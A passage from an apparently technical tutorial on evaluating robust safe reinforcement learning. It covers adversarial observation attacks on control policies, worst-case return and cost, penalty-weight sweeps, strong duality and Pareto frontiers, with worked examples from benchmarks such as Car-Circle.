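They also test an adaptive version of the action-difference attack, which perturbs the observation only when the expected future cost is above a threshold. On Car-Run, the driving task with a speed limit, the policy from standard safe training gave these results:

| Attack | Return | Safety cost |
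|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.16 |
| Adaptive action difference | 559 | 3.7 |
| Maximum cost | 625 | 184 |
| Maximum reward | 625 | 184 |

The adaptive attack changes the car's actions as much as it can, but a large change is not necessarily dangerous. An evaluator using only that attack would have estimated the worst-case cost at 3.7, about a fiftieth of the cost under the other two attacks.

An attack can do so much harm by raising the reward because, as shown earlier, the best safe policy is exactly at the cost limit when tempting policies exist. The attack changes only what the policy observes, so the attacked policy behaves like some other policy. If it gets more reward than the best safe policy, it is a tempting policy and therefore exceeds the limit. On Car-Run, the extra reward comes from extra speed, which pushes a car already at the limit over it.

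The proof applies to an optimal policy and a perturbation set large enough to raise its reward. A policy that earns less than the optimal reward can earn more under perturbation without violating the safety constraint. For example, Liu and colleagues trained one policy against the maximum cost attack, and under that attack its return rose from 506 to 553 while its safety cost stayed near zero.

None of the rows in the table gives a reliable estimate of worst-case return. The lowest return, 559, comes from an attack that was not designed to lower return, so estimating the worst case requires an attack that minimizes Q_r. Every test episode yields both a return and a cost, so it makes sense to record both under every attack and use the lowest return and the highest cost as the worst-case estimates.

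The maximum cost attack does not always produce the highest cost. On Drone-Run, a version of the task with a flying robot, a policy trained with random noise had a cost of 0.04 under the maximum cost attack, 31 under the adaptive action-difference attack and 33 under the maximum reward attack. The maximum cost attack is greedy and relies on a learned estimate of future cost, and either weakness could explain why it failed to produce the higher costs.

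Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, combine the two aims in one attack that minimizes Q_r − λQ_c, where λ sets the weight on cost. The results are hard to use as estimates of either worst-case return or worst-case cost. In their version of Car-Run, the policy trained with their method had a return of 760 undisturbed, 684 under the maximum action difference attack and 900 under the combined attack. Worst-case return cannot exceed nominal return, and the weaker maximum action difference attack had already lowered it to 684, so the 900 adds nothing to the estimate of worst-case return, although they count it in their method's favour.

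### Choosing the budget

Measuring worst-case return at a single disturbance budget ε gives one point on a curve. Suppose policy P has a return of 500 without disturbance and its worst-case return falls by 10 for each 0.01 of budget, while policy Q starts at 450 and falls by 4. P leads by 450 to 430 at ε = 0.05, but Q leads by 410 to 400 at ε = 0.1. Plotting worst-case return over a range of budgets shows where the ranking changes and lets readers compare the policies at the budget that fits their sensors.

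The curve also helps check the attack. A larger perturbation set contains the smaller one, so as the budget grows, the true worst-case return cannot rise and the true worst-case cost cannot fall. If a measured curve violates this by more than noise can explain, the attack has missed the worst case at the larger budget, and the evaluator should use the worse figure from the smaller budget there too. Liu and colleagues found that cost generally rose with the budget under their other attacks but not under the maximum action difference attack, which is one more reason not to read its results as worst-case costs.

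Very small and very large perturbation budgets do little to distinguish policies, because every policy looks robust at one extreme and hopeless at the other. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, in discussing training, that weak perturbations barely change the task and that some strong ones make it unsolvable even for an optimal policy adapted to them. The range of budgets that gives useful comparisons depends on the task. In tests for *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of attacks and defences, a simulated lunar lander was highly vulnerable while a highway-driving task was largely robust. Several defences did more damage than the attacks they were meant to stop, including on the highway task, where one type of policy hardly needed a defence. On a task like that, a defence's effect on nominal return may matter more than its effect under attack.

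### Disturbances linked over time

Most attacks can choose each step's perturbation without regard to the one before. Real faults are often smoother, since a sensor that drifts tends to keep drifting. Xu and colleagues therefore limit how fast the perturbation p can change:

‖p(t) − p(t−1)‖ ≤ m(t), where m(t) = m(t−1) + α‖p(t−1)‖

The limit m(t) grows with the perturbations already used, at a rate set by α, and soon stops having any effect. With α = 0.1 and a perturbation held at its full size ε, m(t) passes 2ε within 20 steps, and no two perturbations inside the budget differ by more than 2ε.

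These time-linked perturbations must also stay within the ordinary budget, so they are a subset of those allowed in an unrestricted attack. Their true worst case therefore cannot be worse than that of the full set. On the Ball-Run task, the standard policy had a cost of 10.6 under the maximum cost attack and 242 under the time-linked one, so the maximum cost attack fell far short of the true worst case. On Car-Run the order was reversed, with a cost of 282 under the maximum cost attack and 31 under the time-linked one.

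Which training method looks safer depends on which of these attacks is used. The table compares policies trained against the maximum cost attack to policies trained with TCRL, which Xu and colleagues designed for time-linked disturbances.

| Task | Max-cost attack: trained against it | Max-cost attack: TCRL | Time-linked attack: trained against max cost | Time-linked attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
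| Ball-Circle | 8.58 | 15.56 | 25.32 | 3.84 |
| Ball-Run | 4.58 | 6.62 | 29.32 | 1.56 |
| Car-Circle | 2.74 | 7.58 | 2.80 | 2.38 |
| Car-Run | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

On all four tasks, each method is safer than the other under the attack it was built for. If we compare each policy's highest safety cost across all the paper's tests, TCRL is safer on the two ball tasks and the older method is safer on the two car tasks. This mixed result is more believable than the result from either attack alone.

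### Disturbances outside the trained set

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari policies trained to withstand small changes to individual pixels. Korkmaz changed the brightness or contrast of the whole screen, rotated or shifted it slightly, blurred it, or added compression artefacts, without tailoring any of these changes to the policy. Over one range of brightness shifts, an adversarially trained policy's performance collapsed completely, while an ordinary policy's performance hardly fell.

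The evidence is mixed for Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarial training makes policies less robust than ordinary training does. When the screen of the game BankHeist was blurred, one adversarially trained policy lost 0.3% of its normalized score, while the ordinary policy lost 98%. In nearly all the other tests at the same settings, every policy lost over 95%, which is too close to total failure to rank them. The curves over a range of strengths are more informative and mostly favour ordinary training. Korkmaz suggests that pixel attacks mainly add fine detail to an image, whereas changes such as brightness affect its coarse structure, so protection against one may not carry over to the other.

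A robust policy can also perform poorly when the kind of disturbance stays the same but the attack and budget change. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested policies released by Liu and colleagues against a new attack that had no access to the policies' internals. On Car-Circle, policies trained against the maximum cost and maximum reward attacks had costs of 65 and 67, compared with 97 for the standard policy. On Drone-Run, they did worse than the standard policy, with costs of 108 and 210 compared with 66. The attack budget was 0.10, two to four times what these policies had trained for, so the results don't contradict the original tests, but they do show how little protection remained beyond those tests.

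A different approach, which penalizes changes in the policy's output under the maximum cost attack, had far lower costs, 0.8 on Car-Circle and 0.0 on Drone-Run. Fan and colleagues report that the lower costs came with lower undisturbed returns, 553 against 1,137 on Drone-Run. The Car-Circle cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5 when the attack could use the policy's own gradients, and Liu and colleagues had measured an average cost of about 90 for this method on the same task at half the budget. Fan and colleagues tested a single trained policy, which may have been unusually good, but more likely their attack missed most of the harm.

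### Episodes that end early

Safety cost is normally a total over the episode, and an episode can end early if the robot crashes or leaves the track. If a drone breaks its safety rule in 10% of steps and flies for the full 300, its cost is 30. If an attack makes it break the rule in 40% of steps and crash after 50, its cost is only 20. With a cost limit of 25, the drone is therefore feasible only under attack, even though it breaks the rule more often and crashes.

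Fan and colleagues met this problem on DroneCircle. As the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of steps with a violation rose from 9% to 26%, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Yet total cost fell from 55 at a budget of 0.05 to 43 at 0.10, so it no longer tracked the danger. Some benchmarks assign no cost to the crash itself. In the driving simulator that Fan and colleagues used, only speeding counts towards the cost. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode without adding to it, so a car that crashes at once gets the lowest possible safety cost.

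To fix this, they report two more numbers alongside the total cost. The violation rate per step is the total number of violations in the test divided by the total number of steps. The termination rate is the share of episodes that end early. Both are necessary because long episodes dominate the violation rate. If 90 drones crash after 10 steps with 5 violations each, and 10 drones fly 300 steps without a violation, the violation rate is only 11.5%, but the termination rate is 90%.

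For a plot with only one safety axis, Fan and colleagues use another rule in their tests with a physical robot. They count each planned step left when the robot leaves the track as a violation, then divide the number of violations by the total number of planned steps. Under this rule, the invented drone scores 10% before the attack and 90% during it.

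## Training the policies that trace the frontier

Attacks and certificates locate a single policy on the plot, but a frontier needs many policies that balance the axes differently. With neural policies, each new point takes a full training run, whereas in the one-variable problem it only required putting another gain into a formula.

### Running a sweep

A sweep repeats one training method, changing a setting that affects the trade-off between objectives and keeping everything else the same. Differences between the resulting policies therefore come either from that setting or from chance. Varying one setting traces a curve, but with three axes the frontier is usually a surface. Covering it takes at least two settings, such as the penalty on safety violations and the size of the disturbances during training.

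The range of penalty weights should be wide enough that the policies at its two ends are useless for opposite reasons, such as a car that ignores the safety zone and a car that barely moves. If the range is narrower, the frontier seems to end where the researcher stopped testing weights. Researchers usually increase the weights by a constant factor rather than a constant amount, because going from 0.1 to 0.2 tends to change a policy more than going from 9.1 to 9.2.

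Each setting needs several seeds, and the results should include all of them, because keeping only the best one rewards luck. Each run should also get the same training budget, including any steps used to train an adversary or pre-train the policy. Five disturbance sizes, 25 penalty weights and 10 seeds multiply to 1,250 runs for one method on one task.

After training, the researcher freezes every policy and runs the same attacks on all of them, with the same budgets, number of episodes and amount of search. A policy trained against ε = 0.05 and one trained against ε = 0.1 should both be tested at both budgets. Training logs are a poor substitute for these tests because they describe a policy that is still changing and cover only the disturbances used in training.

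### Which settings to sweep

The simplest setting is a fixed penalty weight λ on safety cost. Training then maximizes

J(π) − λC(π)

With λ = 2, the policy should accept one more unit of cost only if it brings at least 2 more units of return. On a smooth frontier, perfect training would end at a point where the slope equals λ. A larger λ moves this point toward the steeper part of the curve, where costs are lower.

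Alternatively, the researcher chooses a cost limit d and lets λ adjust itself during training. The common rule, gradient ascent, changes λ in proportion to the excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η is a step size. A cost limit is easier to interpret than λ because it has the same units as the safety rule. However, the trained policy may miss it.

For robustness, the setting usually varied is the attack budget during training. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* includes such a sweep on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Each policy trained with attacks of one constant size was robust at that size but not at much smaller or larger ones. Testing policies from such a sweep at a single budget therefore tends to favour the one trained at that budget. Policies trained with randomly varying attack sizes were robust over a wider range.

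The paper's own method replaces the attack size with a strength parameter α between 0 and 1. At each state, the attack must let a policy adapted to it achieve at least the worst-case return plus a fraction α of the gap between worst-case and nominal return. For example, if the best achievable return from a state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with α = 0.6 the attack must leave at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. The attack can therefore be strong where the robot can recover, but must be weak where one mistake would end the episode. The method trains a network to predict the return for each attack size, finds the largest size that meets the target, and draws the actual sizes at random around that scale.

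Like λ, α sets the rate at which training trades one objective for another. A policy trained this way should switch to a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in nominal return. That factor is 0.43 for α = 0.3 and 1.5 for α = 0.6. On HalfCheetah, values from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and the best, 0.6, gave higher returns than constant or random attack sizes, both with and without attacks. The evidence is limited to three seeds per setting and to attacks on observations, mostly of the type used in training, so a different attack might change the ranking of the settings. The extreme settings mostly produced worse policies, much as gains of 0.4 and 1.2 did in the one-variable problem, so a sweep need not trace the whole frontier.

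*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) proposes RAPO, a method with two strength parameters. The first, ε, limits how far an adversary may shift the next-state probabilities from their nominal values, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second, κ, applies the same kind of limit to how far the adversary may move the weights on a collection of simulators from their original values. The simulators differ in mass, friction and other properties, and the adversary may give more weight to those in which the policy does badly.

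The effect of ε is easy to compute for a single step. Suppose the next state is worth 100 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected value is 50. With ε = 0.025 the adversary can lower the expected value to about 39, and with ε = 0.1 to about 28. Quadrupling the budget doubles the loss, from 11 to 22. Kim and Sreenath prove a similar rule for whole episodes: the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case values grows at most in proportion to √ε. This also limits how much nominal return robust training can sacrifice. If R is the policy with the best worst-case return, N the one with the best nominal return, and c a constant of the task, then

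J(R) ≥ J_wc(R) ≥ J_wc(N) ≥ J(N) − c√ε

In practice the sacrifice may be much smaller than the bound. Kim and Sreenath trained a quadrotor to carry a payload on a cable along a set path. Within the range of payloads and cables seen in training, RAPO had an average error of 7.6 cm, against 7.5 cm for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no robust training. With a heavier payload, a longer cable and stronger disturbances, RAPO's error rose to 9.4 cm and PPO's to 18.2 cm. PPO also crashed in 40% of these episodes, and RAPO in none. Three other robust methods had larger errors than RAPO in both conditions. Because the tests vary the conditions and not ε or κ, they give one point for RAPO rather than a frontier.

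### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

Spoor and colleagues ran a full sweep of λ on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark suite for safe reinforcement learning. In four tasks a small robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four a simulated legged body runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. They also tested three ways of setting λ at two cost limits per task. With 10 seeds per setting, this came to 8 × (25 + 6) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, which took about 57,000 processor-core hours in total.

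The frontiers had three different shapes:

- On Point-Circle, where the robot circles inside a restricted zone, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and then flattens. Above that, allowing more cost gains little return.
- On Point-Button, where the robot has to reach the right button, the slope is about the same everywhere, so each unit of cost buys a similar amount of return.
- On Hopper, a one-legged runner, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

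A cost limit of 25 can therefore be strict on one task and lenient on another. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least one limit from a steep part of the curve and one from a flatter part, for example 15 and 40 on Point-Goal. A steep slope means that greater safety sacrifices a lot of return, not that the task is hard to learn. Slopes also depend on units, since multiplying every reward by 10 makes the curve ten times steeper. The running tasks have steeper curves than the navigation tasks partly because their returns are in the thousands, so comparing slopes between tasks is not very informative.

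The three ways of setting λ were the best fixed value from the sweep, gradient ascent, and a PID rule borrowed from control engineering. A PID rule computes λ from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the latest change in cost, although Spoor and colleagues switched the last term off. On Point-Goal, where the robot drives to a series of targets, the results were as follows, with standard deviations across seeds:

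| How λ is set | Return, limit 10 | Cost, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.80 ± 2.77 | 8.49 ± 4.84 | 23.80 ± 0.92 | 25.48 ± 1.82 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.62 ± 3.12 | 9.06 ± 2.46 | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 |
| PID | 22.34 ± 1.64 | 27.47 ± 2.13 | 24.73 ± 0.70 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |

At a cost limit of 10, gradient ascent has the highest return of the methods that stay within the limit. PID has more than three times that return, but its cost is nearly three times the limit. At a limit of 25, all three methods exceed it, two of them only slightly. Lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduces gradient ascent's return by 71%, or about one unit of return per unit of cost.

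PID may have failed at the lower limit because λ rose too slowly. When the cost is 17 above the limit, gradient ascent with the step size Spoor and colleagues used adds about 0.6 to λ at each update. The accumulating term of the PID rule adds only 0.0017, or about 3 over the 1,750 rounds of training, and the best fixed λ at this limit was 4.67. Spoor and colleagues point out that they tried only one set of PID parameters, so the table is better evidence about those parameters than about PID rules in general.

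On six of the eight tasks, the best method that stayed within the cost limit differed between the two limits. On Walker2d it was gradient ascent at both, and on Point-Goal no method stayed within the higher limit. Some of the changes could be due to chance. On Hopper at a limit of 400, for example, PID beat gradient ascent by 1,713 to 1,683, with standard deviations of around 150. But the overall finding is convincing enough that a ranking at one cost limit should be treated as poor evidence about the ranking at any other.

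Results also vary a lot between seeds. If costs are normally distributed across seeds, more than a third of the gradient-ascent runs on Point-Goal would exceed the limit of 10, even though their average is below it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need, which seems sensible if they will deploy a single policy.

Any sweep of cost limits can be checked without extra runs, because a policy that meets a strict limit also meets a looser one. The best return therefore cannot fall as the limit rises. On Ant, a four-legged runner, gradient ascent had a return of 3,387 at a cost of 28 when trained for a limit of 25, but 2,727 at a cost of 323 when trained for a limit of 400, so the runs for the looser limit were well below the frontier. Pooling the policies from all settings before marking the non-dominated ones removes such points.

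The frontier also depends on the training algorithm. On Point-Circle, Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep with SAC, another standard algorithm, using 15 values of λ and five seeds. The curve had a different shape from PPO's and a worse trade-off.

### Policies that no penalty weight can find

Sweeping λ can miss parts of the frontier however finely the values are spaced. Suppose that only three policies are available, each with the same cost in every episode:

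| Policy | Return | Safety cost | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Q | 260 | 25 | 185 | 160 | 135 |
| R | 400 | 50 | 250 | 200 | 150 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the frontier. But Q scores higher than P only if λ is below 2.4, and higher than R only if λ is above 5.6. No λ satisfies both, so Q never has the highest score. This is because Q lies below the straight line from P to R, where the frontier bends inward, and a weighted sum cannot select a point below such a line.

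A cost limit of 25 does select Q, because it excludes R and Q has a higher return than P, but the training method has to enforce the limit directly. Suppose instead that the method adjusts λ automatically and always finds the best policy for the current λ. When λ is above 4, it finds P, whose cost is under the limit, so λ falls. When λ is below 4, it finds R, whose cost is over the limit, so λ rises. Training keeps switching between P and R and never produces Q.

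This would rarely matter for nominal return and cost if training were perfect. Both are averages weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. For any two policies, some randomized policy has visit frequencies halfway between theirs, so its return and cost are also halfway between theirs. The frontier of all randomized policies therefore cannot bend inward.

The curve for Hopper does bend inward at a cost of about 300, where it goes from flatter to steeper. The likely causes are imperfect training and the smoothing of the curve. The way Spoor and colleagues apply λ may also contribute. They multiply it by the ratio between the sizes of the reward and cost gradients, and they update that ratio throughout training. A fixed λ therefore doesn't set a fixed exchange rate between reward and cost, and it doesn't equal the slope of the frontier.

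### Why worst-case limits are harder

With worst-case return and cost, the frontier can bend inward even if training is perfect. When the dynamics are known, J − λC is the return for a modified reward, so finding the best policy for a given λ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that worst-case return and worst-case cost can come from different dynamics, and then no single modified reward combines them.

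*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* illustrates the consequence with a small example, which can be pictured as a machine that is either working or in service. The machine earns 1 point of return for each step at work and 1 point of service credit for each step in service, and each step counts half as much as the one before. While the machine works, the policy can request service, which succeeds with a probability anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Service always lasts one step. The task is to maximize worst-case return while keeping worst-case service credit above a threshold.

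If the success probability were known, return and credit would add up to 2 for every policy, since every step earns one or the other, and the frontier would be a straight line. But the worst case for return is a probability of 0.75, which takes the machine away from work often, and the worst case for credit is 0.25. Writing v for the worst-case credit, the worst-case return becomes

(2 − v) / (1 + v), for v from 0 to 2/9

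This curve bends inward along its whole length, so no value of λ makes an intermediate policy optimal. The weighted sum is highest for the policy that never requests service when λ is below 2.45, and for the one that always does when λ is above 2.45.

In optimization theory, this is a failure of strong duality, meaning the best weighted sum no longer gives the true solution of the constrained problem. The paper's numerical illustration uses a threshold of 1, which no policy can reach because the highest worst-case credit is 2/9. With a threshold of 1/9, the best policy that randomizes at each step requests service 47% of the time and has a worst-case return of 1.700, while the weighted-sum calculation gives 1.727. This small gap is enough to prove that strong duality can fail.

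### Mixing two policies

Choosing one of two policies at random before each episode fills in the inward bends. Say the operator runs policy A with probability w and policy B otherwise, and that the adversary cannot see the draw. Under any disturbance ν, the average return is

wJ(A, ν) + (1 − w)J(B, ν)

Neither policy can do worse than its own worst case, so the first term is at least wJ_wc(A) and the second at least (1 − w)J_wc(B). The same argument applies to cost with the inequality reversed:

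J_wc(mix) ≥ wJ_wc(A) + (1 − w)J_wc(B)

C_wc(mix) ≤ wC_wc(A) + (1 − w)C_wc(B)

The mixture can do better than these averages if the two policies have different weaknesses. Suppose A returns 300 when the car is pushed left and 400 when it is pushed right, and B does the opposite. Both have a worst-case return of 300, but an even mixture returns 350 on average whichever way the car is pushed. If the adversary can see which policy was drawn, it picks the worse push for that policy and the mixture returns only 300. An adversary that reacts to the car's movements may soon infer which policy is driving, so the weighted average is the safer figure to plot.

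Mixing can change which policy an operator should choose. In the invented table of four cars, B had a nominal return of 400 and a worst-case return of 300, while D had 330 and 310. Without mixing, an operator who had to guarantee 305 would have to choose D. An even mixture of B and D guarantees an average return of at least 305, with a nominal return of 365 and a worst-case cost of at most 5.

In the machine example, tossing a coin before each episode to choose between never and always requesting service gives a worst-case credit of 1/9 and a worst-case return of 1.727, which closes the gap. Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that strong duality holds in general when such mixtures are allowed and some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. They define a mixture's worst-case value as the weighted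 average of its policies' worst-case values, which assumes that the adversary sees which policy was drawn.

Even with strong duality, the weighted problem can still be hard to solve for a given λ. Zhang and colleagues solve it efficiently for one kind of perturbation set, in which the next state follows the nominal dynamics with probability 1 − β and the adversary chooses it otherwise. If the task also has a failure state that ends all reward, the robust problem reduces to an ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − β). With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.05, the effective planning horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17.

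A mixture of policies meets a cost limit only on average. An even mixture of P and R has an average return of 300, higher than Q's 260, and its average cost of 25 meets the limit, but half of its episodes have a cost of 50. If the operator picks the policy at random once per vehicle instead of once per trip, half of the vehicles break the limit on every trip. Under a stricter rule that allows at most 5% of episodes to exceed a cost of 25, the mixture can use R only 5% of the time, and its average return drops to 210, which makes Q the better choice. Plots should label mixtures and give the costs of both policies.

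### Searching for a single policy under worst-case limits

When a mixture isn't acceptable, training has to handle the limits directly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* presents a method, RRPO, that uses no λ. If the current policy breaks a limit, the next update tries only to reduce that violation. If the policy meets every limit and its worst-case return is at least as good as the best so far, RRPO saves the policy and raises its target return. If the policy meets every limit but its worst-case return is below the target, the next update tries to raise that return. The paper proves that RRPO gets close to the best feasible policy, but longer training does not remove the remaining error, which can grow in proportion to the size of the perturbation set.

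Kitamura and colleagues turn the problem around. They fix a target b for worst-case return and look for a policy that makes the largest shortfall

max(b − J_wc(π), C_wc(π) − d)

zero or less. If they find one, they raise the target, and otherwise they lower it, halving the range each time. Ten halvings narrow a range of 500 to about 0.5. With the three policies above and a limit of 25, a target of 250 succeeds because Q meets it. A target of 300 fails, since P and Q fall short on return and R exceeds the limit. The search therefore settles on Q at 260, which no λ could select. Each update follows only the worse of the two shortfalls. This avoids another problem with weighted sums, in which the gradients of return and cost cancel out and training stops at a poor policy.

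In Kitamura and colleagues' experiments, with five constraints and 10 seeds, this method found feasible policies in all three settings, while the λ-based methods failed in some. But they have since withdrawn their main theoretical result, a guarantee that the method always gets close to the best policy. The proof assumed that gradient steps on the largest shortfall cannot get stuck.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that gradient methods can get stuck even without constraints. In a problem with three states and two possible sets of dynamics, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 when 0.1 is attainable, and small gradient steps from it don't reduce that cost. Kitamura and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to find a nearly optimal policy under worst-case constraints, and NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies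 those constraints. Both results hold even when every possible set of dynamics is known and an algorithm can quickly compute the worst case of any policy, so measuring the worst case is not the only difficulty.

Searching for a policy that meets a target return still makes sense, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such policy exists. Restarting from different initial policies and pooling results from several methods reduce the risk of missing one.

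### Letting an algorithm choose the next policy

A sweep fixes its settings in advance and may use many runs on uninteresting parts of the curve. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) instead chooses each new setting based on the results so far. Its controllers have only a few adjustable parameters. After each test, a statistical model predicts the performance and robustness of every untested setting, with an uncertainty for each prediction.

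The algorithm then picks the setting with the largest expected increase in hypervolume. With two axes, hypervolume is the area of the plot that the tested controllers dominate. For example, controllers scoring (2, 5) and (4, 3) together dominate an area of 16, measured from the origin. A third controller at (3, 4.5) would add 1.5, and one at (1, 4) would add nothing because the controller at (2, 5) already dominates it. The search favours settings that might extend the frontier or fill a gap in it.

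Turchetta and colleagues tested this method on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by turning a horizontal arm. The method outperformed a search that optimized performance alone, both when they tuned the controller in simulation and then moved it to the real device and when they tuned it on the device from the start.

Some researchers measure robustness by stability margins instead of worst-case return. The upper gain margin is the largest factor by which the motor command can grow before the system becomes unstable, and the delay margin is the longest measurement delay the controller can tolerate. Both are easy to test on a real device, but they can rank controllers differently from worst-case return. In the one-variable problem, the upper gain margin is 2/k, which is 3.24 for the nominal optimum, k = 0.618, and only 2 for k = 1. If measurements arrive one step late, the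 controller with k = 0.618 still settles, while the one with k = 1 oscillates forever. With the upper gain margin as the robustness axis, the frontier would consist of the gains up to 0.618, nearly all of which are off the frontier when the axis is the worst-case ratio.

This kind of search cannot tune a neural network's thousands of weights directly. It could instead choose the training settings λ and ε, testing each pair with a full training run. With 50 runs, this may trace the frontier better than an evenly spaced grid. But the searches for two methods would test different settings, so a fair comparison would at least have to give both methods the same number of runs.

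## Reading a published comparison on all three axes

Liu and colleagues trained each of their seven methods at a single setting, so their results give one point per method rather than a curve. A reader can still build a frontier from these points. The experiment dates from 2022 and its methods are not the current best, but the paper reports the return and cost of every method under every attack, so readers can repeat the steps below.

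### Seven methods on the circle task

In the Car-Circle task, a car has to circle without leaving its zone. An episode lasts 300 steps, each step outside the zone costs 1, and the cost limit is 5. All seven methods build on PPO-Lagrangian (PPOL), which is PPO with a cost penalty whose weight adapts during training.

- PPOL-vanilla is this algorithm with no robust training.
- PPOL-random adds random noise to the observations during training.
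- SA-PPOL penalizes changes in the policy's output under the maximum action difference attack. SA-PPOL(MC) and SA-PPOL(MR) do the same with the maximum cost and maximum reward attacks.
- ADV-PPOL(MC) and ADV-PPOL(MR) collect their training episodes while the maximum cost or maximum reward attack is running.

The main results cover the adaptive action-difference, maximum cost and maximum reward attacks. Each value is an average over five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run. The table shows each method's nominal return, its lowest return over the three attacks and its highest cost over them.

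| Method | Nominal return | Lowest attacked return | Highest attacked cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOL-vanilla | 446.83 | 248.05 | 89.23 |
| PPOL-random | 429.57 | 289.17 | 95.23 |
| SA-PPOL | 435.83 | 295.38 | 126.30 |
| SA-PPOL(MC) | 439.18 | 311.04 | 91.07 |
| SA-PPOL(MR) | 419.90 | 317.01 | 99.30 |
| ADV-PPOL(MC) | 270.25 | 248.43 | 8.99 |
| ADV-PPOL(MR) | 274.69 | 219.29 | 2.21 |

The first five methods have nominal returns above 400, but under attack their cars spend about 30% or more of the episode outside the zone. The two ADV-PPOL methods keep the car inside for at least 97% of the episode and have about 60% of PPOL-vanilla's nominal return.

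### Finding the non-dominated set

When there are no ties, nothing can dominate the best policy on any single axis. That settles three of the seven at once. PPOL-vanilla has the highest nominal return, SA-PPOL(MR) the highest attacked return and ADV-PPOL(MR) the lowest cost. The other four need checking:

- SA-PPOL(MC) stays. Only PPOL-vanilla has a higher nominal return, and its attacked return is 63 lower.
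- PPOL-random goes. SA-PPOL(MC) beats it by 10 on nominal return, 22 on attacked return and 4 on cost.
- SA-PPOL goes too. SA-PPOL(MC) beats it by 3, 16 and 35.
- ADV-PPOL(MC) stays. Only ADV-PPOL(MR) has a lower cost, and its attacked return is 29 lower.

Five of the seven methods are therefore non-dominated. They include the method with the lowest attacked cost and one whose attacked cost is 45 times as high, so the frontier rules out very little. Some of the margins are also small compared with the variation between runs.

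### Leaving out an axis

A paper that plots only two of the three quantities gets a different frontier for each pair.

| Axes | Non-dominated methods |
|---|---|
| All three | PPOL-vanilla, SA-PPOL(MC), SA-PPOL(MR), ADV-PPOL(MC), ADV-PPOL(MR) |
| Nominal and attacked return | PPOL-vanilla, SA-PPOL(MC), SA-PPOL(MR) |
| Nominal return and attacked cost | PPOL-vanilla, ADV-PPOL(MR) |
| Attacked return and attacked cost | SA-PPOL(MC), SA-PPOL(MR), ADV-PPOL(MC), ADV-PPOL(MR) |

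If cost is left out, both ADV-PPOL methods drop off the Pareto frontier, although they are the only two with a low cost under attack. A robustness paper that plotted only the two kinds of return would make them look like bad methods. Every method still on the frontier has a cost under attack at least 17 times the limit.

Leaving attacked return out of the comparison makes PPOL-vanilla dominate the other four high-return methods. The SA-PPOL variants then seem to have gained nothing from robust training, because their gain was in attacked return. Leaving out nominal return instead removes PPOL-vanilla from the frontier, because ADV-PPOL(MC) dominates it. ADV-PPOL(MC) has a far lower cost and an attacked return 0.38 higher, though the difference in return is meaningless when the standard deviations are 41 and 22.

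If there are no ties, adding an axis can put methods on the frontier but never take them off. If nominal cost were a fourth axis here, PPOL-random would return to the frontier, because its nominal cost is 0.06, compared with 0.27 for SA-PPOL(MC). Both are far below the limit of 5, so the difference has no practical value. An author who wants a method on the frontier can usually find an axis that puts it there, which is a good reason to choose the axes before seeing the results.

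### Applying a cost limit

As with the four invented cars, a cost limit removes the infeasible methods first and then leaves only the two returns to compare.

| Limit on attacked cost | Methods left |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 5 (the task's own limit) | ADV-PPOL(MR) |
| 10 | ADV-PPOL(MC), ADV-PPOL(MR) |
| 90 | PPOL-vanilla, ADV-PPOL(MC) |
| 92 | PPOL-vanilla, SA-PPOL(MC) |
| 100 or more | PPOL-vanilla, SA-PPOL(MC), SA-PPOL(MR) |

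Loosening the limit on safety violation can remove a method from the frontier as well as add one. ADV-PPOL(MR) is the only feasible method at a limit of 5, but at 90 PPOL-vanilla also becomes feasible and dominates it on both worst-case and nominal return.

The limit also has to apply to the right cost. All seven methods have a nominal cost below 1.4, so a limit of 5 on nominal cost excludes none of them. That leaves only the two returns to compare, and both ADV-PPOL methods drop off the frontier.

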